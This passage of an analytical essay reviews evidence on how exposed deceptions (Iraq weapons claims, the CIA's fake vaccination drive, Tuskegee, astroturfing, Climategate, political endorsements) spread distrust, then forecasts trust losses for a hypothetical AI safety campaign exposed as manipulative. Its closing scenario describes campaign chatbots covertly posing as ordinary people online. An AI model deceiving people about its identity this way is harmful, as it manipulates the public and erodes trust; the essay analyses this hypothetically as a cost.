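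Most Britons already thought the weapons evidence was exaggerated in June 2003, before the occupation had clearly failed, so their suspicion did not depend on that failure. The later rise in suspicion in the United States is harder to interpret, because casualties were mounting while the search for weapons was finding none.

Opinion of the war also failed to recover when conditions improved. Pew's *Public Attitudes Toward the War in Iraq* (2008) reports that Americans had grown more positive about the situation there over the previous year, yet the share who thought the original decision wrong rose from 49% to 54%. A 2008 Gallup poll found that 32% of Americans considered the war a mistake because it lacked sufficient justification, while 18% cited mishandling. People evidently cared about the reasons for going to war apart from how the war went, though those who found the justification insufficient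 did not necessarily think it dishonest.

Strong goes further and argues that the selling of the war damaged Blair's government more than the war itself did. His best evidence is a survey of people who had voted in 2005. In it, 60% agreed that the real issue was not whether Britain had been right to go to Iraq but that people and Parliament "were lied to about the reasons for going". That statement combines two claims, and some respondents may have been agreeing with whatever the interviewer read out. In the same survey, 69% agreed that Britain should be proud of bringing democracy to Iraq, and 59% agreed that the invasion had turned the Muslim world against the West.

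The Conservatives provide a rough comparison, because they had supported the invasion but had not produced the dossier. They gained 33 seats in 2005, while Labour lost 47. This is only weak evidence that voters were punishing Labour for the weapons claims, because Labour was also responsible for running the war and the Conservatives were not. Labour had also been in power for eight years, which gave voters many other reasons to leave it.

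Pollsters also cannot fill the gaps by asking people afterwards what they used to think. In February 2003, 63% of Americans favoured sending ground troops, but only 38% remembered supporting the operation when asked in 2015 (YouGov, *To many British people it now feels unimaginable that we ever supported* the war). People who misremember their view of a war probably also misremember how much they trusted the leaders who started it.

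As in the pandemic, the causes may also have strengthened one another. A family might have accepted a son's death as necessary to remove a danger, then found it unbearable after learning that the danger had not existed.

Comparing what happened with an honest alternative is harder still. Stanyer cites a MORI poll from March 2003 in which 63% of Britons opposed a war, but only 17% would have opposed one with UN backing and proof that Iraq was hiding weapons. A candid dossier would have admitted there was no such proof. Parliament might then have refused to join the invasion, and Blair would not have had to deal with an exposed exaggeration or a failed occupation.

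## What people did after covert misuse of medical programmes was revealed

The Iraq polls recorded opinions rather than actions, and they had no comparison group because the whole public had heard the same false claims. Two medical scandals allow better comparisons. Journalists exposed a fake vaccination drive in Pakistan and the Tuskegee syphilis study in the United States. Economists later used vaccination cards, health surveys and death records to compare people the news probably affected a lot with people it probably affected less.

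### The CIA's vaccination drive in Abbottabad

In 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted to compare DNA from the children there with DNA from his sister, who had died in Boston. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers without telling them the real purpose. In March 2011 they began giving hepatitis B vaccine in a poor neighbourhood, then moved to the rich suburb where the compound was. The vaccine seems to have been genuine, but Scientific American's *How the CIA's Fake Vaccination Campaign Endangers Us All* reports that the team left the poor neighbourhood after the first of three doses.

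American forces killed bin Laden in May, and on 11 July *The Guardian* revealed the ruse. The Pakistani Taliban, who had claimed for years that vaccines were a Western plot to sterilise Muslims, could now point to a real plot, and they stepped up their campaign. A Taliban religious edict of June 2012 cited Afridi as proof that polio workers "could also be spies".

### Comparing children born before and after the news

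*In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2022) estimated how these events affected vaccination. Most Pakistani children who get a polio vaccine have their first dose within three months of birth. Parents of a child born in January 2011 had therefore usually decided whether to vaccinate before the news broke, while parents of a child born that August decided after it.

Vaccination could have changed between those months for many reasons, so the researchers also compared districts. They expected the largest change where many people sympathised with the Taliban, judging sympathy by the vote for a coalition of Islamist parties in the 2008 election. The coalition won 3% nationally but more than 20% in some districts.

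Suppose that in a district with few Islamist voters, 50% of the older children and 49% of the younger ones had received the vaccine, while in a district with many, the shares were 40% and 29%. Vaccination fell by 1 percentage point in the first district and 11 in the second, so the estimated effect is 10 points. The comparison accounts for lasting differences between districts and for anything that affected the whole country equally. Like other natural experiments, it assumes that the two kinds of district would otherwise have changed similarly.

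The data covered 18,795 children born between January 2010 and July 2012. Vaccination rates fell by 23% to 39%, depending on the vaccine, in districts at the 90th percentile of Islamist support relative to districts at the 10th, a difference of about 10 or 11 percentage points. The table gives estimates from the 2021 working paper by Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, in percentage points for each standard deviation of Islamist support. The vaccination rates are low partly because the researchers counted only doses the interviewer saw recorded on the child's vaccination card.

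| First dose of | Share vaccinated | Change, all children | Change, boys | Change, girls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polio vaccine | 42% | −5.8 | −4.5 | −7.3 |
| Diphtheria, pertussis and tetanus vaccine | 45% | −5.4 | −3.9 | −7.0 |
| Measles vaccine | 28% | −5.4 | −4.2 | −6.6 |
| All three | 25% | −5.7 | −4.4 | −7.3 |

The gap between boys and girls was statistically significant only for the first two vaccines. Afridi's team had used the hepatitis B vaccine, which was not one of the three, so parents' distrust extended to vaccines other than the one in the scandal.

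Among children born before the news, vaccination was not already falling faster in districts with stronger Islamist support, which supports the comparison. The estimates also changed little when the researchers allowed for differences in mothers' education, access to health care, local incomes and armed conflict. The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The working paper estimates a fall of 12% to 20% for each standard deviation increase in Islamist support, while a summary published by the Cato Institute gives 9% to 13%.

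The comparison would have shown no effect if the news had reduced vaccination rates by the same number of percentage points in every district. However, in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, children of the same age were about as likely to have had their vaccines after the revelation as before it. The news therefore seems to have changed little there, unless vaccination would otherwise have risen.

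### Whether parents refused or vaccinators stayed away

Vaccination can also fall because vaccinators stop visiting homes. The Taliban began a campaign of killing vaccinators in July 2012, which could have kept others away from the districts where vaccination fell most.

Several findings count against this explanation. The last children in the sample were born in the month the killings began, and the sample leaves out the tribal areas where the violence was worst. Government records show that the number and scope of polio drives did not change differently in more and less Islamist districts. When Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann accounted for the number of drives during each child's first months, the estimated fall in polio vaccination grew slightly, from 5.8 points to 6.0. Vaccinators who could not reach a village would also have missed boys and girls equally.

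For each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, the share of parents with a sick child who consulted a hospital, clinic or government health worker also fell by 6 percentage points, from an average of 92%. The share of mothers who had a traditional attendant at the birth rose by nearly 4 percentage points, from an average of 33%, although the number of births in health facilities did not change. These figures suggest that some families came to distrust official medicine in general.

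Polio cases also rose, by about 0.8 per district per year for each additional standard deviation of Islamist support, compared with an average of 0.9. This evidence is weaker than the vaccination figures because the researchers had case counts only for 2009, 2010, 2011 and 2014. Half of 2011 came before the revelation, and by 2014 the attacks on vaccinators were well under way. Munoz Blanco (2024) found that polio also increased in Pashtun districts that received more displaced people, whose children were less often vaccinated. A study summarised by The Communication Initiative found that polio incidence was 73% higher in months of high insecurity, and attributed the lower vaccination in those months to vaccinators' reduced access. Refusals probably contributed to the later outbreaks, but nobody has shown how much.

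### The revelation and the Taliban's use of it

The main estimates combine the effect of the news about the ruse with that of the Taliban's new propaganda campaign. Researchers could not separate the two because Pakistan had no districts where parents heard only the news or only the propaganda.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann tried to test whether news of the ruse had itself put parents off, using a 2013 survey of 7,648 people about where they got their news. Vaccination fell most where people relied on religious leaders, relatives and word of mouth. If the news itself had put parents off, vaccination should have fallen most where people followed and trusted Pakistan's mainstream newspapers and television, which had covered the ruse well. It also fell more where more people both supported the Taliban and got their news mainly from religious leaders. The larger fall among girls also fits the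 explanation that rumours put parents off, because the sterilisation rumour was mostly about girls, whereas a spy posing as a vaccinator threatens girls no more than boys.

These results make it likely that propaganda did much of the damage, but they have two weaknesses. The survey took place two years after the revelation, and the revelation may have changed whom people trusted. The mainstream outlets also generally defended vaccines, so their audiences heard the news along with reassurance. The results therefore compare people who heard the news with a friendly explanation to people who heard it with a hostile one, and do not show how people would have reacted to the facts alone.

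Propaganda alone does not explain the effect either. The Taliban had been attacking vaccines since the early 2000s, yet vaccination was not falling faster in Islamist districts just before July 2011. Something changed that summer, possibly the volume of the propaganda as well as its credibility. In the Cato Institute summary, the researchers attribute the effect to the ruse and the propaganda together, saying the ruse made existing rumours easier to believe and so helped them spread.

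A true revelation can make a false rumour more believable. Suppose a mother thinks there is a 10% chance that her local preacher, who has said that vaccination drives are a cover for spying, is well informed about them. She expects such a claim to be right 80% of the time if the preacher making it is well informed and 5% of the time if he is ignorant. When a newspaper confirms that one drive was a cover for spying, the chance that he is well informed rises to (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 64%. She now has much more reason to believe him when he says that polio drops will sterilise her daughter, although the newspaper reported nothing about sterilisation.

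Exposing a deception can therefore lead people to trust the deceiver's enemies more, as well as the deceiver less. The harm depends on what those enemies were already saying and how many people were willing to listen. In Pakistan, the enemies already had a story, their own radio broadcasts and sympathetic mosques. A deceiver without organised opponents might lose much less trust, even if the deception were equally bad.

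### Tuskegee and Black men's use of doctors

From 1932 the US Public Health Service followed about 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, around two-thirds of whom had syphilis. Most of the men believed they were being treated for "bad blood", but the doctors wanted to observe the untreated disease and withheld penicillin even after it became the standard cure in the mid-1940s. *More on the Tuskegee Study of Untreated Syphilis* (White, 2020) points to published tables showing that some of the men did receive effective treatment, in some cases with penicillin, contrary to the common belief that none did.

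The study was never secret among doctors. *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* notes that the study's researchers published updates in medical journals while it was running. The public learned of it in 1972, when the Associated Press reported the story.

In *Tuskegee and the Health of Black Men*, Alsan and Wanamaker (2016) tested whether the 1972 disclosure kept other Black men away from doctors. They assumed that men who lived nearer to Tuskegee would identify more closely with the victims, so they measured whether the gap between Black and white men aged 45 to 74 changed more near Tuskegee than far away after 1972. As a check, they repeated the analysis with Black women in place of white men. The table shows the estimated effect on Black men of living one standard deviation (about 700 to 800 kilometres) closer to Tuskegee.

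| Outcome for Black men after 1972 | Compared with white men | Compared with Black women |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts with a doctor outside hospital, per year | −1.3 | −1.0 |
| Chance of a hospital admission in a year | −1.7 points | −1.2 points |
| Deaths from chronic disease | +5% | +9% |
| Deaths from all causes | +3% | +7% |

Contacts with doctors fell by 20% to 30% of the earlier average. Men who went into hospital stayed longer, which suggests they had waited until they were sicker. Alsan and Wanamaker calculate that the disclosure shortened Black men's life expectancy at 45 by up to 1.4 years, about 35% of the gap between Black and white men in 1980.

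Some details fit an explanation based on distrust. Visits to dentists, who had no part in the scandal, did not fall. The effect was larger among men with less education, who had more in common with the victims, and smaller among veterans, who had dealt with doctors in the armed forces.

Kaestner (2024), in *The Tuskegee Syphilis Experiment*, reassessed the data and argues that Alsan and Wanamaker relied on "unsupported theoretical assumptions and faulty empirical methods" and have no credible evidence that the Tuskegee study raised Black men's mortality. Kaestner accepts, however, that the study could plausibly have created mistrust.

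Alsan and Wanamaker's own checks also give some reason for caution. They repeated the analysis of doctor visits 49 times, each time measuring distance from a different state instead of from Macon County. About 8% of these locations produced an effect at least as large, so something else about the Deep South could be responsible. Among southerners alone, the estimate for visits was about the same size but no longer statistically significant. The estimates for deaths held within the South, but they are surprisingly large. Alsan and Wanamaker cite research in which opening a community health centre reduced adult deaths by at most 2%, whereas their own figures imply that a news story raised deaths by more than that.

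Alsan and Wanamaker expected to find no effect among Black women, because women had usually met doctors during childbirth and had less reason to identify with male victims. But women heard the same news about the same profession, so the lack of an effect among them could also mean that something other than the news was affecting men.

The evidence that trust itself fell is the weakest part of the case. Alsan and Wanamaker found that Black men who lived nearer Tuskegee were more likely to distrust doctors' judgement, by 9 to 12 percentage points for each standard deviation closer. These answers come from a 1998 survey, and the researchers had no earlier answers to compare them with. The fall in medical visits is plausible but uncertain, and the 1.4 years of lost life have not been established as an effect of the revelation.

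### Deceptions that were not for the victims' good

Neither programme deceived people for their own good. Catching bin Laden may have benefited the wider public, but the team used the children in Abbottabad to try to find him, and gave many of them only one dose of a three-dose course. The doctors at Tuskegee let men go blind or die when they could have cured them. People who learned of these programmes had reason to doubt medical workers' intentions as well as their honesty.

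That difference matters because people who accept medical care trust both the honesty and the good intentions of those providing it. A mother who learned that officials had exaggerated the danger of measles to get children vaccinated might stop believing their figures but still assume that they wanted her child to be healthy. The falls in Pakistan and Alabama are therefore probably larger than the fall after a well-meant exaggeration of similar prominence. Neither case can show how much larger, because neither has a comparison group that discovered a benevolent deception. The advantage of good intentions could also be small, since the experiments on paternalistic lies found that people often doubt the liar's good intentions.

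The Tuskegee news, like the news from Iraq, revealed deaths as well as deceit, so its effects can't be attributed to deceit alone. The effects of deceit are easier to isolate in Pakistan, where the ruse is not known to have physically harmed any child. Pakistan also allows a better comparison with honesty than most real events do. The vaccination drive lasted a few weeks in a single city, so it can't have raised trust in vaccinators across the country before it was exposed. Vaccination before July 2011 is therefore a reasonable guide to what honest conduct would have produced.

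### How long people stayed away

In Pakistan the effect began to weaken after about a year. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that children born after mid-2012 were less affected than those born just after the revelation. One possible reason is that vaccinators had begun to work with local religious leaders and carried religious texts and videos that described vaccines as safe and acceptable in Islam. Memories may also have faded, and in April 2013 the Taliban promised not to interfere with polio drives if nobody used them for spying. No one has tested which of these mattered.

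However, vaccination rates remained lower among children born around the time of the revelation. A temporary loss of trust can have lasting consequences if people have to make an important decision during that period.

Some early predictions were far too pessimistic. In 2013 Leslie Roberts, a public health researcher, told Scientific American that the ruse could conceivably delay the eradication of polio by 20 years and cause 100,000 additional cases. Polio still survives in Pakistan and Afghanistan, but there were 650 cases worldwide in 2011, and even 20 years at that rate would produce 13,000. According to the Atlantic Council's *How terrorism imperils Pakistan's polio eradication efforts* (2026), Pakistan had 6 cases in 2023, 74 in 2024 and about 30 in 2025.

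Hostility to vaccinators has outlasted the fall in vaccination that the economists measured. The Taliban still ban door-to-door vaccination in areas they influence, and attacks on polio campaigns have killed 96 people since 2012. *How Drone Strikes and a Fake Vaccination Program Have Inhibited Polio Eradication* (2017) argues that the ruse convinced militants their suspicions were right. Its evidence is that Pakistan's polio cases rose and fell with the number of American drone strikes until 2012, then increased while the strikes declined. National trends alone can't rule out other causes, such as displacement. The Atlantic Council lists the ruse as one source of suspicion among several, and reports that some families now refuse vaccines to bargain for clean water or health care.

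The evidence from Tuskegee suggests a much longer effect, but it is weaker for later years. Alsan and Wanamaker's data on doctor visits end in 1977, and they caution that persistent effects are harder to identify. *The lasting impact of the Tuskegee Syphilis Study* (2024) found that the gap in COVID-19 vaccine uptake between places with many and few Black residents closed more slowly in counties nearer Tuskegee. The researchers found no such pattern around Tulsa, where a white mob massacred Black residents in 1921. Hou, one of the researchers, told the University of Georgia that this was because the government had not been involved in Tulsa. But Tulsa is only one comparison, and half a century of other differences between the Deep South and the rest of the country could also have affected vaccination.

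The two cases may differ because, after exposure, vaccinators in Pakistan returned to the same homes almost every month, with new arguments and the support of local clerics. A family that refused in 2011 therefore had many chances to reconsider. But an older man in Alabama who stopped seeing doctors had to seek care again on his own, and while he stayed away he could learn nothing that might change his mind.

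## How one group's exposed deception affects trust in others

Most of the health workers whom Pakistani families avoided after the Abbottabad ruse had taken no part in it. Spillover is a loss of trust in people or organisations that did not deceive anyone, and their own honesty cannot prevent it. In Pakistan, Taliban propaganda helped spread distrust, so it is hard to say how much spillover the ruse would have caused by itself. Survey experiments can show whether distrust spreads without such a campaign.

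### Campaigns that pose as citizens' movements

Astroturfing is the practice of passing off a sponsored campaign as a citizens' movement. Alloing, Fournier and colleagues (2026), in *Inauthentic Authenticity*, trace the word to a story about the US senator Lloyd Bentsen, who received a flood of letters against a tax rise on alcohol in 1985 and supposedly remarked that a Texan could tell grass roots from AstroTurf, a brand of artificial grass. The deception is about who is speaking, so a campaign could astroturf for a good cause without saying anything false about the cause.

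In *Poisoning the Well*, Walker and Le describe two survey experiments in which participants learned that a local advocacy organisation was a front for a corporation (in one experiment) or a think tank (in the other). Some participants read that the sponsor had a very good reputation, some that it had a poor one, and some read nothing about it. In both experiments, the revelation significantly reduced trust in advocacy groups overall, not just in the front.

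Walker and Le call the mechanism categorical stigmatisation. People usually trust advocacy groups as a category because they assume the groups speak for the citizens they claim to represent. When a front group is exposed, people learn that an organisation can look exactly like a citizens' group without being one, which gives them a reason to doubt every group that looks the same.

Some of this doubt is reasonable. Suppose a resident thinks there is an 80% chance that fronts are rare (2% of local groups) and a 20% chance that they are common (30%). She therefore expects about 8% of groups to be fronts. If a group chosen at random turns out to be one, the chance that fronts are common rises to (0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.02), or 79%. She should then expect about 24% of the other groups to be fronts.

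But journalists look for fronts, and would probably find one even if fronts were rare, so a newspaper story should change her mind much less than this. If she treats the group in the story as if it had been picked at random, she will distrust honest groups more than the evidence warrants.

Lock and Seele (2017), in *The Consequences of Astroturf Lobbying for Trust and Authenticity*, measured trust in the astroturfing organisation itself. They based their experiment on a Swiss referendum about executive pay. Before the vote, a student job agency working for the "no" side's PR firm advertised for students to open fake email accounts, pose as "critical citizens" and post comments against the proposal. The people responsible said they had acted on their own initiative to protect Switzerland as a place for industry, so they too claimed to be serving the public.

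The participants were business students at a German university. Some read an anonymised version of this story, while others read that a pro-business student association had allied with the business lobby to argue against the proposal. Among the 82 students who gave usable answers, trust in the organisation averaged 2.82 out of 7 in the first group and 3.58 in the second, a large difference (d ≈ 0.8). Ratings of its authenticity differed less (3.30 against 3.74), and that difference was just short of statistical significance.

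Even the organisation that used real supporters scored below the midpoint for trust. Lock and Seele suggest that astroturfing may have taught people to suspect genuine movements. They found that students who thought such lobbying was common trusted the organisation less, whichever story they had read. That would fit spillover, but students who already distrusted lobbyists may have assumed that they lobby a lot. The low scores might also reflect the campaign's aim, since a campaign to protect executives' bonuses might not have won much trust in any case.

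Little other research exists to settle the matter. Alloing and colleagues found 2,120 articles published between 1986 and 2022 that mentioned astroturfing in their title, abstract or keywords, but only 41 that mentioned it in the title and dealt solely with it.

### The climate scientists' emails

In November 2009, more than a thousand emails and other documents from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit appeared online after someone hacked its server. Critics said the documents showed that British and American scientists had altered their results to make global warming look worse, suppressed research they disagreed with, and conspired to delete messages covered by freedom of information requests. In the most quoted email, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote of a "trick" to "hide the decline" in some tree-ring records. Jones and his correspondent Michael Mann, of Pennsylvania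 State University, said that critics had taken such phrases out of context.

An independent investigation cleared Jones, and Mann's university cleared him on all four charges it considered. According to *Trust in Scientists*, by Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, several inquiries, including one by the US Environmental Protection Agency, found nothing to support the claim that scientists had conspired to manipulate data. "Climategate", as critics named it, was therefore an alleged deception rather than an exposed one. But many people who followed the news believed the allegation, and it concerned only a few scientists, so surveys about scientists in general can show whether distrust spread.

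*Climategate, Public Opinion, and the Loss of Trust* (Leiserowitz, Maibach and colleagues, 2012) compared surveys of 2,164 Americans in autumn 2008 and 1,001 around New Year 2010, about a month after the Climategate story reached the mainstream news. Belief that global warming was happening fell from 71% to 57%. Trust in scientists as a source of information about it fell by 9 points, mainly among conservatives and people with strongly individualistic views.

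Only about a quarter of Americans had followed the story even a little. Of these, 69% agreed that scientists had changed their results to make warming look worse, and 53% said the story had reduced their trust in climate scientists.

Stanford researchers reached a different conclusion. Jon Krosnick, who led their surveys, said the publicity had "no meaningful impact" on confidence in climate scientists, as quoted in *Majority of Americans continue to believe that global warming is real* (Shwartz, 2010). The table compares the two sets of surveys. Its June figure comes from Stanford University's *Global Warming Poll* (2010).

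| Date | Had at least moderate trust in what scientists say about the environment (Stanford) | Trusted scientists as a source on global warming (Leiserowitz and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 72% | – |
| 2008 | 68% | 83% |
| November 2009 | 70% | – |
| New Year 2010 | – | 74% |
| June 2010 | 71% | – |
| 2020 | 74% | – |

Krosnick based his statement on the November survey, which can't support it because the interviews ran from 17 to 29 November, when the story was only just breaking. The June 2010 figure is much better evidence, because by then people had had half a year to absorb the news. Trust was still no lower than in 2008.

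### Why the surveys disagree

The two teams' findings about the emails are fairly similar. In the June poll, 32% of Americans remembered hearing about them, close to the 29% in the survey by Leiserowitz and colleagues. In the June poll, 9% of all adults said the emails showed that climate scientists should not be trusted, while about 13% in the other survey said the story had reduced their trust. According to Stanford's Political Psychology Research Group, 71% of those who remembered the affair could not recall any details.

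The disagreement is about overall trust, and much of it probably comes from differences in the questions. The Stanford survey asked about the environment in general, and a person can doubt what scientists say about warming but believe what they say about polluted rivers. It also let people who were unsure choose "a moderate amount" of trust, whereas the other survey made them choose between trust and distrust.

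Timing probably mattered too. Leiserowitz and his co-authors interviewed people near the height of the publicity. By June, according to George Mason University Center for Climate Change Communication's *Americans' Global Warming Beliefs and Attitudes* (2010), belief in warming had recovered four points, to 61%. Some of the remaining gap could be due to chance, because the June poll had a margin of error of 4.4 points.

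The emails also can't explain the whole fall in belief. About 12% of Americans said the story had made them more certain that warming was not happening. Even if all of them had previously believed in warming, they would not account for a 14-point fall, and many were probably sceptics already. Leiserowitz and colleagues consider other causes, including the poor economy, a new administration and Congress, declining news coverage of climate change and unusual winter weather.

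An apparently honest mistake may have done as much harm as the alleged deception. That same winter, the public learned that the UN's Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had wrongly forecast that Himalayan glaciers were likely to disappear by 2035. Fewer people remembered hearing about mistakes in the panel's reports (24%) than about the emails, but 13% of all adults said the mistakes showed that its reports should not be trusted. That is over half of those who remembered the mistakes, compared with just over a quarter for the emails. However, the question about the mistakes concerned trust in the reports, while the one about the emails concerned trust in scientists.

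The affair had little visible long-term effect on the national figures. Trust on the environment was slightly higher in 2020 than in 2006. Princeton University's *Public interest in climate change unshaken by scandal, but unstirred by science* (2014) reports that Google searches for "global warming hoax" soon returned to their earlier level. The researchers took this as a sign that scepticism had not grown. Carbon Brief's *What Google searches can and can't reveal about climate skepticism* objects that search data don't measure opinions, and that people who look up an alleged hoax may only want to know what happened.

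Average trust can also stay steady while a minority becomes firmly distrustful. In June 2012, 35% of Americans thought that scientists who said humans were causing warming had reached that conclusion dishonestly, for economic or political reasons. There is no earlier figure for comparison, so it is unclear whether the emails had increased this share.

### People who did follow the story

Television weathercasters followed the emails closely, though most Americans did not. *"Climategate" Undermined Belief in Global Warming Among Many American TV Meteorologists* (Maibach, Witte and Wilson, 2011) reports a survey of 571 weathercasters from January and February 2010. Of these, 82% had heard of the affair, and nearly all of those had followed it at least a little.

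Among weathercasters who had followed the story, 42% said it had made them more certain that global warming was not happening, and 2% said it had made them more certain that it was. The share who said they had become more certain it was not happening was 57% among conservatives, 43% among moderates and 15% among liberals. Professional certification in meteorology made no significant difference. Knowing more about the weather than the average viewer does not seem to have kept their politics from affecting how they interpreted the story.

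Weathercasters who had followed the affair trusted climate scientists less than those who had not (2.8 against 3.2 on a four-point scale). They also had less trust in state climatologists and the federal weather agencies, whose staff were not at the centre of the scandal. Maibach and colleagues raise the possibility that distrustful people were keener to follow the story. This is a more likely explanation than spillover, because the weathercasters who followed it also trusted politicians and the mainstream media less, and the emails gave them no obvious reason to do so.

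### Scientific bodies that take political sides

Experiments can rule out this kind of self-selection. Several have tested the effect of a scientific or professional body openly taking a political side, which is not deceptive but can also damage trust in others. In 2020 the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang (2023), in *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, told half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design. The table shows the effect of the endorsement in standard deviations, with asterisks marking statistically significant results.

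| Outcome | Trump supporters | Biden supporters |
|---|---|---|
| *Nature* is well informed | −0.85* | +0.11* |
| *Nature* is unbiased | −0.63* | +0.05 |
| Asked for *Nature*'s article on vaccines | −0.29* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are well informed | −0.13* | +0.05 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16* | +0.02 |
| Human-caused climate change is real | −0.02 | +0.01 |

The fall in Trump supporters' trust in American scientists was 15% to 25% as large as the fall in their trust in *Nature*. News of the endorsement also reduced the share of them who asked for the journal's article on how well vaccines worked against new coronavirus variants by 14 percentage points, from 37%. The endorsement did not noticeably change anyone's view of the candidates, so the journal lost trust among Trump supporters with almost no benefit to the candidate it endorsed.

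Zhang also asked participants beforehand how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed a candidate. Trump supporters who thought it very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust in the journal as those who were sure it had. This suggests that people were learning something new about the journal, not just reacting to a mention of politics. It also fits the calculation about fronts, in which someone who already knows how common fronts are learns nothing from an exposure.

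*Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public* (Clark, Isch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which spillover was proportionally larger. The researchers invented an organisation called Get Outdoors: Park Rangers of America and told some participants that it had endorsed Biden or Donald Trump. Trust in the organisation fell sharply. Trust in park rangers generally fell by about half as much, on a rough conversion of the reported effect sizes, although the fall after the Biden endorsement was only marginally significant.

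Participants were not much more forgiving when the organisation endorsed their own candidate. Both Trump and Biden supporters trusted it less afterwards. *Nature* did slightly better among Biden supporters, perhaps because a science journal has some standing to criticise a government's handling of a pandemic, while park rangers have no special knowledge of presidential candidates.

In another experiment, Clark and colleagues invented a society of economics professors that invited a former governor to speak and then discussed how one party's values should shape its research. This reduced trust in economists in general. When the society instead discussed how to keep politics out of research, trust was no higher than in a control group. If trust works this way outside the experiment, honest members of a profession may struggle to undo the effect of a colleague's conduct by advertising their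 own neutrality.

Individual scientists face a similar loss of credibility. In *Politicized scientists*, Alabrese, Capozza and Garg had 4,000 Americans rate invented academic profiles. Participants found politically neutral scientists the most credible, and found the others less credible the stronger their political posts were.

### Open and concealed advocacy

Supporting a policy seems to be much safer for experts than supporting a candidate, probably because half the electorate learns from an endorsement that the speaker is on the other side. Zhang cites an earlier experiment by Kotcher and colleagues in which scientists who openly argued for climate policies did little or no damage to their own credibility or that of other scientists. In the survey of 68 countries by Cologna and colleagues, 49% of people agreed that scientists should actively advocate for specific policies and 23% disagreed.

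A campaign that works through a front group also prevents people from allowing for its interests when they judge its claims, as late disclosure of a sponsor does. If they later discover the front, they learn that the campaign misled them about who was speaking, and have to wonder what else it has hidden.

The experiment by Lock and Seele comes closest to isolating the effect of concealment, because both of its campaigns argued against the same proposal on behalf of the same interests. But one campaign had real supporters and the other had paid impostors, so the difference in trust reflects fake participation as well as secrecy. A cleaner test would give two organisations the same supporters, funding and message, and have only one hide its backer until the end.

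Such a test would also need to measure trust in uninvolved groups, which Lock and Seele did not. Open endorsements caused spillover in the experiments by Zhang and by Clark and colleagues, and hidden sponsorship caused it in those by Walker and Le. Because these studies used different organisations and questions, they can't show which spreads more distrust. Openness protects an organisation from a charge of dishonesty, but it will not fully protect uninvolved groups from distrust if the organisation takes a partisan position.

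### When distrust is likely to spread

Distrust spreads most easily between organisations that share a label. The invented group had "Park Rangers of America" in its name, which implied that it spoke for the whole profession, and participants knew nothing else about the politics of park rangers. An organisation can also come to represent others because it is well known. Zhang suggests that *Nature* affected trust in scientists because people see such a famous journal as typical of science, and doubts that a less prominent journal would have the same effect.

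People can also judge organisations separately once they have learned to tell them apart, as Americans did with the armed forces and the White House during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. People cannot do this with small campaign groups they know only as "activists", so they may distrust a new group because of the conduct of one it has never worked with.

How far distrust spreads depends on the audience as much as on the label. Conservatives lost the most trust in scientists around the time of the emails, and Trump supporters were the only ones whose trust in scientists fell after the *Nature* endorsement. But the most cynical people have little trust to lose, and Trump supporters who fully expected an endorsement reacted least. The people most likely to extend their distrust to others are therefore those who have a political reason to suspect the source but still have some trust in it.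 In a survey, they may be hard to distinguish from people who distrusted it all along.

Independent sources can limit the damage if they do not seem to belong to the discredited group. *Endorsements vs. information* describes an October 2020 experiment on Americans' intention to get vaccinated against COVID-19. Trump's endorsement of a vaccine reduced that intention by 9 percentage points, while an endorsement by Anthony Fauci, whom participants of both parties then treated as a medical expert, increased it by 5.5. When people saw both endorsements, Fauci's cancelled out the negative effect of Trump's. This shows that a second source can keep people listening to advice when they reject the first, although nobody in the experiment had deceived anyone. Support from local clerics may have helped vaccinators in Pakistan in the same way.

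These people have to seem independent to the audience, and they have to stay convinced themselves. In January 2010, 56% of Americans trusted television weather reporters about global warming, a larger share than trusted the president or the news media. The reporters were well placed to explain what the emails did and did not show, but the same story had just made many of them more doubtful about global warming.

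## What the evidence predicts for an AI safety campaign exposed as manipulative

No study has yet measured how public trust changes when an AI safety campaign is exposed as misleading. A prediction therefore has to combine findings from medicine, war and advertising with a few recent experiments on AI and one scandal in which researchers secretly used AI to argue with people online.

Suppose a campaign wants governments to agree on limits for the most powerful AI systems, and its staff sincerely believe this would make everyone safer. They could mislead the public in several ways:

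- They exaggerate the risk. Privately they put the chance of a catastrophe within ten years at 5%, but their advertisements say 50%, and somebody leaks the emails.
- They hide their sponsor. The campaign presents itself as a citizens' group, but an AI company pays for nearly all of its work.
- They use AI to persuade people covertly. Their chatbots join online discussions as ordinary people with invented life stories.

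The table gives a prediction for each case. Losses are in standard deviations relative to an honest campaign for the same policy, and apply to people who hear about the deception and believe it happened. The predictions are rough judgements based mostly on experiments about other subjects.

| Deception | Trust in the campaigners | Trust in other safety researchers | Later warnings | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
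| Exaggerated risk | Falls by 0.3 to 0.5, mainly trust in their honesty | Falls by 0.05 to 0.25 | People discount them | Fairly high for direction, low for size |
| Hidden sponsor | Falls by 0.4 to 0.8, including trust in their motives | Falls by 0.05 to 0.4, most for little-known groups | People discount them, especially if the sponsor would gain | Fairly high for direction, low for size |
| Covert persuasion by AI | Falls by at least 0.4 | Probably falls, by an unknown amount | People discount them and suspect that online supporters are fake | Moderate for direction, very low for size |

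### Exaggerated risk claims

The lower figure for exaggeration is close to the 0.34 standard deviations of trust that the official lost through overconfidence in the experiment by Batteux and colleagues. The upper figure allows for leaked emails that rule out an honest mistake, though Maxey's results suggest that this might not add much to the loss. The exaggeration would be a paternalistic lie, and people often doubt the intentions behind those, so they might not believe campaigners who said they meant well.

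The estimates for other researchers come from the two endorsement experiments, in which trust in a whole profession fell about one-sixth to one-half as much as trust in the organisation that had taken sides. These ratios may not carry over from endorsement to deception.

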